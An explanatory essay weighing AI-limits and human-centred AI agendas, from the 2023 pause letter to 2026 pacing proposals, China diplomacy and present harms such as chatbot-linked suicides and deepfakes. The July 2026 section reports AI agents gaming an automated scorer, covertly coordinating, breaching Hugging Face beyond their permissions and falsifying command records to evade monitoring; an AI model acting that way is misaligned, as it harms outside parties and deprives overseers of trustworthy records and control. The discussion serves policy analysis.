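# Whether slowing advanced AI and human-centred AI design are competing or complementary agendas

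## The two agendas and where they came from

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and became the best-known early statement of the *limits agenda*, the demand that development of the most capable AI systems halt, slow down or stay under a cap until someone can show that people will be able to control them. Supporters of a second programme, the *human-centred agenda*, want companies to design AI for the people it affects and to answer to those people, and they prioritise the harms that AI already does. Since 2023 the two camps have argued over whether they get in each other's way, often conflating quite different demands.

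### From a pause to pacing

The 2023 signatories wrote that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that AI research in general could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market.

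Most people remember the letter for its proposed six-month pause, but the signatories also asked for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help tell synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. Liability and auditing are as useful against a biased hiring tool as against a system that has escaped its operators. The first footnote cites both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a standard text on the dangers of machines cleverer than people, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the harms of large language models. The four objected to the letter within days. By 5 May, 27,565 people had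 signed it, but no leading laboratory had announced that it would comply.

Campaigners and journalists often use four words interchangeably, though they mean different things. A *pause* stops development for a time. A *slowdown* reduces its speed. *Pacing* means having the tools to choose the speed, fast or slow. A *prohibition* forbids a kind of system outright.

The next landmark came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ...", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though their companies were in the race that the March signatories had wanted to stop. Signing committed them to little, since the statement did not call for a pause, a regulator or any rules. Extinction is the plainest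 form of *existential risk*, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the power to shape its future. The limits camp worries most that this could happen through *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

Three years later, employees of the firms that build *frontier models* (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and the number soon reached 1,171. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to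 develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Stan pointed out, they did not ask in the statement for a stop, or even for a slower pace now. Some signatories wanted more than that. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, added in a personal comment that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the signatories, and on 12 September he asked for the speed itself to come down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. One was *recursive self-improvement*: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, among them the AI platform Hugging Face. A more capable swarm with the same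 faults, he feared, might within six to twelve months take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
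- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Pacing, he added, "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. He also thought the 2023 pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much; he compared it to studying human psychology in bacteria. With current models, an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. His objection to the 2023 pause is fair if the purpose of a pause is technical research, but it has less force against the other half of the 2023 letter, since a government can set up a regulator or write a liability rule without a powerful model to study.

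Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Their positions differed. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise on evaluators, but saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on the slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which sells AI widely, backed independent auditors and in the same post asked the industry to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold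 new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about the danger Amodei described, because the swarm did its damage while OpenAI was still evaluating it.

Outsiders asked why the companies should choose the speed at all. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics of such proposals often fear *regulatory capture*, in which firms shape regulation in their own favour. Amodei acknowledged in the essay that people accuse Anthropic of this.

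The demand for a prohibition has a separate history. It appeared in the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules in place. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, but the sponsors' own summary also covers systems that *match* it "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a much lower threshold, and a prosecutor might argue that some existing systems meet it. The newspaper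 considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps towards legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first. He proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that for an initial 60 to 90 days a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next generation, except for safety work, and that regulators could block a model that crosses a capability threshold without a matching gain in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power,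 but he proposed no values for them.

Anthropic's own practice is less strict than the law its chief executive wants. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks, to January, in the first stage of training the company's next model.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* collected mostly hostile reactions, as one might expect from a progressive outlet that campaigns on the issue, but the critics had different reasons. Casar wanted a ban. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thought that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubted that anyone can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, in which case official tests might only give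 companies a stamp of approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked many of the proposals but distrusted Anthropic. He said the only federal bill it had backed was an industry draft from October that contained *preemption*, meaning that it would override state laws. Amodei, however, wrote in his essay that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave companies' liability for harm intact. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but it can't settle Bullock's complaint, which is about what Anthropic will lobby for.

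### Two sources of the human-centred agenda

The term "human-centred" predates the debate between the two agendas. From the 1980s, researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, argued that engineers should watch real users at work, build early versions, test them with those users and revise. An international standard, now ISO 9241-210, turned this into a procedure. In the resulting practice, called *human-centred design*, designers start from people's needs and make sure people can understand, direct and override the system. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, developed the best-known version for AI.

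The other source is research on fairness, accountability and labour, which grew quickly in the mid-2010s. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that a score US courts used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender misclassified up to about a third of darker-skinned women but fewer than one in a hundred lighter-skinned men. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) described the badly paid people who label data and filter content so that such products seem automatic. Findings like these gave the agenda its concern with *present harms*, the damage AI already does, which also includes deepfake abuse, surveillance and harm to children.

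These traditions can diverge because the person who uses a system is often not the person it affects. A hiring tool may give a recruiter clear explanations and an override button without giving rejected applicants anyone to complain to, or even letting them know that the tool exists.

So people who call for "human-centred AI" may mean any of three things. They may be recommending a design method, which an engineer at a frontier laboratory can adopt without slowing anything down. They may be claiming that the people whom AI already harms should come first, which leaves the choice of method open. Or they may be using a campaign slogan. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) carried a photograph of Sanders speaking on 15 September, the month he proposed the ban, at a conference on AI legislation called the Pro-Human Assembly. One photograph is weak evidence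 about a movement, but it shows the sponsor of a strict limit on advanced AI speaking at an event whose name would suit the human-centred agenda equally well.

### Labels, and a quarrel older than 2023

The research community behind the limits agenda is usually called *AI safety*, and the one behind the human-centred agenda *AI ethics*, but the match is imperfect. Amodei has worked on AI safety since about 2016 but rejects a pause. Laura Weidinger of Google led a 2021 survey of the ethical and social harms of language models and signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The 2023 letter cites her survey alongside Bostrom's work.

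"Near-term" and "long-term" are worse labels because they can refer to when a harm arrives, how advanced the system behind it is, or how certain the harm is. Amodei now gives a horizon of six to twelve months for a catastrophic swarm, though writers once classed loss of control as a long-term risk. Discrimination by automated systems, the supposed near-term problem, has lasted a decade and may well last several more.

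The quarrel was in print years before the pause letter. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (*Nature*, 2016), Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed way to assess how those systems affected people. This is an early form of the *distraction claim*, the view that concern about existential risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms. Three years later, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division into two camps a mistake and asked for more work on the connections between them. Ó hÉigeartaigh later signed the 2023 pause letter, so at least one of its supporters had already rejected the choice between present and future risks that its critics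 thought it imposed.

### What it would mean for the agendas to compete

Two agendas can compete for *attention*, so that reporters, voters or legislators who hear more about extinction give less time or concern to discrimination and deepfakes, or the reverse. Experiments and counts of news coverage can test whether this happens. A frightening story about one kind of AI might also make people warier of every kind.

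The two agendas can compete for money, staff and research posts, but it is hard to know when they do, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. A donor who funds research on loss of control takes money from the study of biased hiring tools only if that donor would otherwise have funded it, and many donors might have given the money to something unrelated to AI.

The two agendas can also compete over the *content of law*, when a provision one side wants weakens or displaces one the other side wants. Preemption is the clearest case. A federal act that imposed strict tests on frontier models but cancelled state rules on chatbots for children would advance the limits agenda and set back the human-centred one. A liability rule that covered both botnets and biased hiring tools would help both agendas.

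The two agendas can compete in one area and complement each other in another. For example, two organisations may seek the same grant while lobbying for the same clause, or have separate funders but want bills that cannot both pass. We should therefore ask separately, for attention, resources and the content of the law, whether progress for one agenda makes progress for the other more likely, less likely or neither.

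## The case for limiting advanced AI first

People who want to limit advanced AI first don't usually deny that biased hiring tools or deepfakes hurt people, but they claim that loss of control differs from those harms in ways that should give it priority. Their reasons are independent, so a reader can, for example, accept the one about timing and doubt the one about law.

### Why loss of control might deserve priority

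The best-known reason for limiting advanced AI first is that nobody could repair the damage it might cause. When courts rely on a biased score to predict reoffending, journalists can expose it, judges can drop it and the state can compensate the defendants, however slowly and badly. After human extinction nobody would be left to do any of this, and after a loss of control over AI the survivors would lack the means. Common Dreams quotes a September 2026 statement in which Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned that we are "on the cusp of irreversible change". Many present harms, such as twenty years in prison, are also irreversible for the person who suffers them, so the argument has to rest on whether a society can notice its mistake and change course.

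The harm would also fall on everyone, including people who never use AI and people whom existing systems already treat badly. Hardly any of them have agreed to the risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Hours later Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Some philosophers also count all the people who would never be born. That makes the stakes vastly larger, but it also makes everyone now alive count for almost nothing by comparison, which many readers find absurd. The argument for limiting advanced AI doesn't need to include future people, because the risk to the eight billion people now alive is enough to support it.

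Another reason to limit advanced AI first is that political institutions move slowly, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He puts the window for a catastrophic swarm of agents at March to September 2027. With the House of Representatives home to campaign, Common Dreams thought legislation unlikely before a new Congress sat in January 2027. Even if that Congress passed a bill at once, a new regulator would have only months to hire staff and write rules. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, concludes that governments and companies that wait for proof of danger will either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means.

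*Pacing the Frontier* argues for having the means to slow advanced AI but does not call for a slowdown. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed it while saying that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might become necessary.

The signatories also appealed to competition, and their reasoning has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race together. Each still does better by racing, because it wins the market if its rival slows and avoids falling behind if its rival races, so both race. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* compares this to nuclear weapons, where the best strategy for well-meaning governments was still risky for everyone. It also lists a counterargument, that it isn't clear which way AI will push the many competitive situations in the world.

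Amodei believes in a partial solution, a "race to the top" in which a company adopts a safe practice, attracts recruits by doing so and shames its rivals into copying it. Anthropic's waiting periods suggest that a company can slow down by some weeks without anyone's permission, but no frontier company has yet slowed by a year while its rivals carried on.

The last reason is a gap in the law. An American employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program makes the choice, but no federal statute forbids a company to train a system it may be unable to control. Common Dreams describes a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as the first federal framework for AI safety. It also describes a stronger bill from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block models it considers unsafe, a power officials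 presumably lack now. Liability law is little help in a catastrophe, because a lawsuit requires a living claimant and a defendant who can pay. California partly fills the gap by requiring the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Discrimination law may also do little for applicants who never learn that an employer used a biased hiring tool.

### The arithmetic of priority

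A rough sum explains why some people would put a tiny reduction in this risk ahead of large and certain benefits elsewhere. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. Among 8 billion people it saves

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected lives.

"Expected" means averaged over what might happen. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the policy makes no difference, and in the remaining one it saves everybody. On average, that saves far more people than a rival policy that is certain to save 10,000. A limit on AI would match the rival if it cut the chance of extinction by just one in 800,000.

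The number of lives a policy can be expected to save depends on how much it lowers the chance of extinction. A policy that can't change a 10% chance saves nobody, while one that lowers a 0.1% chance to 0.09% saves 800,000 expected lives. The total risk matters only indirectly, because it affects how believable the reduction is. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points is a thousandth of a 10% risk but a tenth of a 0.1% risk. So even if Hubinger's figure is right, it does not establish that any particular limit is worth having.

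The result also depends on whether the policy lowers the risk. A limit could raise the risk if it drove development into secret projects or let a less careful developer take the lead. If the policy helps with probability *p* and otherwise does equal harm, the expected saving is (2*p* − 1) × 800,000 lives. The table also gives the result for a policy whose harm if it fails is twice its benefit if it works.

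| Probability that the policy helps | Cuts the risk by 0.01 points or raises it by 0.01 | Cuts the risk by 0.01 points or raises it by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 640,000 lives saved | 560,000 lives saved |
| 60% | 160,000 lives saved | 160,000 lives lost |
| 50% | no effect | 400,000 lives lost |

If the possible good and harm are equal in size, the limit has a higher expected value than the policy that certainly saves 10,000 people only when *p* is above about 50.6%. Nobody can judge the effects of an AI treaty to within half a percentage point, so the calculation can't show which policy is better when *p* is near 50%. It strongly favours limits only for someone who is already fairly sure that they help.

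Delay can also do harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a slowdown delayed a treatment by one year, and that treatment would have saved a million people in that year, the loss would exceed the 800,000. The calculation also includes only deaths, so it leaves out people who are refused a job by a faulty program and victims of deepfakes.

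Some supporters of preparation accept much of this. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says its authors "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", partly because governments might regulate badly. It therefore recommends intervening only in work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and slowing everything else as little as possible. That seems the right response to doubt about whether pacing does more good than harm, although it supports a narrower programme than a general pause.

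### How improbable a disaster must be before we may ignore it

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks.

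Price and Connolly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called this "a serious failure of judgement". Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, developed the reply on his own a year later in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024), arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. Who has to prove what depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one would be much worse. Criminal courts instead require strong proof before they convict, because convicting an innocent person is the worse error there.

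To work out how much risk from AI is acceptable, Price begins with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it nearer 1 in 100. With eight billion lives at stake, we should want AI to be much safer than the shuttle, and Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from "species-threatening AI".

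He does not say what in AI corresponds to a flight. If it is the release of a frontier model, and companies release 100 a year, a risk of 1 in 10 million per release adds up to about 1 in 100,000 per year. But his argument holds without this detail, because hardly anyone who dismisses the danger has shown that it is nearly as low as either number. He also points out that *Nature*'s editors had not gathered expertise comparable to that of the worried scientists, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

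Price establishes a duty to investigate this risk, but not a duty to put it first. He asks for a research community that deals with short-term and long-term risks together, and calls the polarisation between them "a wholly unnecessary distraction". He also does not really answer the editors' first reason. If frightening talk makes governments race, the talk itself raises the risk, however low the bar for taking that risk seriously.

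A common objection is that all these probabilities are guesses, because there are no earlier cases of a technology wiping out its makers from which to calculate a rate. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* adds the suspicion that clever people can build an argument around an emotion and then use their intelligence to dismiss the evidence against it. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice.

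A reader commenting on the newsletter of Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, gave a more practical answer, which is to work out how probable the disaster would have to be to change a given decision before estimating how probable it is. If any probability above 0.1% would justify the same inspection, it may not matter that one expert says 2% and another says 10%.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance that within a decade we develop technology "we can't be confident humanity would survive" is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* objects that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, because there are so many decades in which it could. That would be a fair starting point if we knew nothing about the 2020s, but it is less persuasive when AI companies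 say they may be close to automating their own research.

But the 1% is only the chance that the technology arrives, so we still have to multiply it by the chance that things then go wrong. If that second chance is 10%, again for illustration, the result is 0.1%, which is 10,000 times Price's limit.

The opposite worry, known as *Pascal's mugging*, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can stop any project by describing a big enough catastrophe. Price answers that in AI the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". That answer relies on estimates that critics call guesses. Still, guesswork is a poor reason for refusing to investigate, since investigation could improve the estimates. It is a bigger problem for setting priorities, which requires estimating how much a given policy would change a risk that nobody can measure.

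### What happened in July 2026

Until 2026 the case for limits rested mainly on theory and laboratory demonstrations. Its supporters now point to the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing two models, an unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the models ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, and that some had far more capacity for reasoning than customers can buy. Some of the exercises may have been impossible. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress put the number at roughly 200 and considered them the trigger.

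OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, for an outside investigation. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had turned a file-sharing system into a message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and then designed a malicious upload that made the company's servers release unrelated files. Hundreds of agents were using the upload within hours, and about 700 joined the attack in all.

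Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. She had assumed, as early reports said, that the agents were stealing answers to the test, but they already had a general method for producing the answer to any exercise. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while it ran another.

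OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May and judged it as much a failure of alignment as of security.

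Other companies had incidents too. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and Common Dreams mentions further hacking reports from OpenAI and Google. Amodei considers these less severe than the Hugging Face attack but says every frontier company should act as if that attack had happened to it.

This is strong evidence on the question of control. A leading developer intended its agents to work separately and offline, but they did neither, and the developer failed to see what they were doing at the time. The falsified commands matter most in the long run, because people who supervise AI systems rely heavily on such records. The investigators looked only at 7 to 13 July, worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and could not rule out more thorough falsification.

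The evidence that advanced AI could cause extinction is much weaker. Nobody was hurt in the incident. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI found no malicious intent. The agents were trying to score well on a test. Supporters of limits reply that their theory never required malice, only a system that harms people because they are in the way of its goal. That is a fair reply, but tricking a scorer is still far from disempowering humanity. Cotra feels that the incident is "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. This is her personal opinion, and there is no scale to check it against. By Amodei's own account, even the botnet he fears would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be terrible but far short of extinction.

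A sceptic can also blame the incident on ordinary carelessness, citing weak safeguards, tasks that may have had no solution, and alarms that nobody followed up. OpenAI's remedies, such as tighter isolation and better monitoring, are ordinary security measures. If they work, the incident is an argument for competent security rather than for slower progress. Supporters of limits answer that companies in a race skimp on this kind of care, and that the next models may be better at getting round safeguards.

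The second half of their evidence is about speed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' warning about automated research in *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI added that progress might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. According to Amodei, models that could barely produce a coherent line of code four years earlier now write most of the code at major AI companies. But writing code is only part of research, and companies that sell these models gain from making them sound powerful. Most employees also did not sign the warning. Zvi quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The others may have had doubts, been cautious about their jobs or just not been asked.

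### Enforcement and China

Even someone who accepts all this may think a slowdown is hopeless. A limit that only careful companies obey could leave frontier AI development to careless ones, and many Americans fear that it would give China the lead. The first responses from the American and Chinese governments were discouraging. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

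Amodei proposes slowing down while the democracies are ahead. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier and that one Chinese company had joined them. In September 2026 he wanted to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible to give them "breathing room", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists two further measures: protecting models against theft and acting against unauthorised *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Anthropic believes such measures could secure the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months.

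Amodei hopes to gain an "extra year or two" for safety work, but a slowdown of that length by the democracies alone could use up their entire lead over China. The lead would shrink more slowly if Chinese developers depend on distillation, since a slower frontier would give them less to copy, but it would be risky to count on this. Amodei's plan can therefore gain some months without China's agreement, but probably needs that agreement for anything longer. He considers a global deal to pause while governments negotiate "unlikely".

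Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, and for how long. He also asks why we should assume that a country that built AI powerful enough to make manufacturing, energy and alliances irrelevant would still control it. This last question is the best reply to the China objection, because a government that loses control of its own system gains nothing from having built it first. But it persuades only people who already think loss of control is fairly likely. A leader who puts that risk at one in a thousand, and the risk of a decisive Chinese advantage at one in three, will keep racing.

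Agreement also depends on tone. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and would start from what both countries stand to lose, as the Cold War talks on limiting strategic arms did. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, also recommends borrowing from arms control, where rivals with little trust in each other still had to check compliance. The analogy is weaker on verification. Inspectors could count missiles, but they would have to test a rival's best models from the inside to apply the capability thresholds that Amodei prefers, which is a lot to ask of either government.

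The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they would hold regular discussions, with the next due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but could not agree on what to call the technology. In the official texts reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, while the Chinese State Council refers simply to AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the two countries to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

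On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The US Treasury Secretary described this understanding on television, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* it appears in no written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi went further, saying the two countries should work together so that AI "remains under human control". Neither government has promised to slow AI training. At about the same time, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, an incident channel would have been useful, but only after OpenAI had worked out whose agents they were.

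## The case for putting present harms first

The pause letter cites *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied to the letter on 31 March 2023 in a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded. They objected that the letter ignored three kinds of harm: companies exploit workers and take other people's data on a huge scale to build products that enrich a handful of firms; synthetic text and images reproduce prejudice and make it harder to know what is true; and power is concentrated in a few hands. They blamed this neglect on *longtermism*, the view that we should give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

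They agreed with some of the letter. They had themselves proposed watermarks for synthetic media in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, but they did not want academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" to make them either. They wanted the people AI affects to have a say, including migrants who face automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies take, and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produce.

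The four asked for rules on transparency and accountability. People should always know when they are looking at synthetic media. Companies should disclose their training data and the internal design of their models, make sure their tools are safe, and answer for what the tools produce. The four did not ask for any particular speed of development, and they rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run".

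Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong, since its signatories worried about machine-made propaganda and asked for auditing and liability. But the letter doesn't mention the people who label data or the artists. The reply is also less mild than it looks, because having to establish the safety of a general-purpose model before selling it might be harder for a company than waiting six months.

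Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument that August in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (*Scientific American*, 2023). They pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and urged policymakers to rely on research into such harms rather than on papers from company laboratories.

### What present harms look like

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case and said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations that November. In January 2026 it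 and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide in her case whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in his conversations, about six times as often as he did, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responded that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if all these figures are right, we can't tell from them what would have happened without the chatbot.

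OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and some may have received good advice, so the figure measures how many vulnerable people depend on the product's design, not how many it has harmed.

A lawsuit over hiring software is much larger in scale. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue his age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The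 ruling was preliminary and did not establish that the tools discriminate, which Workday denies.

There is little doubt that deepfakes do harm. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. Even a tenth of that total would be appalling. X restricted the feature in January, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. Giving Grok's users better controls would not have helped the people in the pictures, most of whom had not consented.

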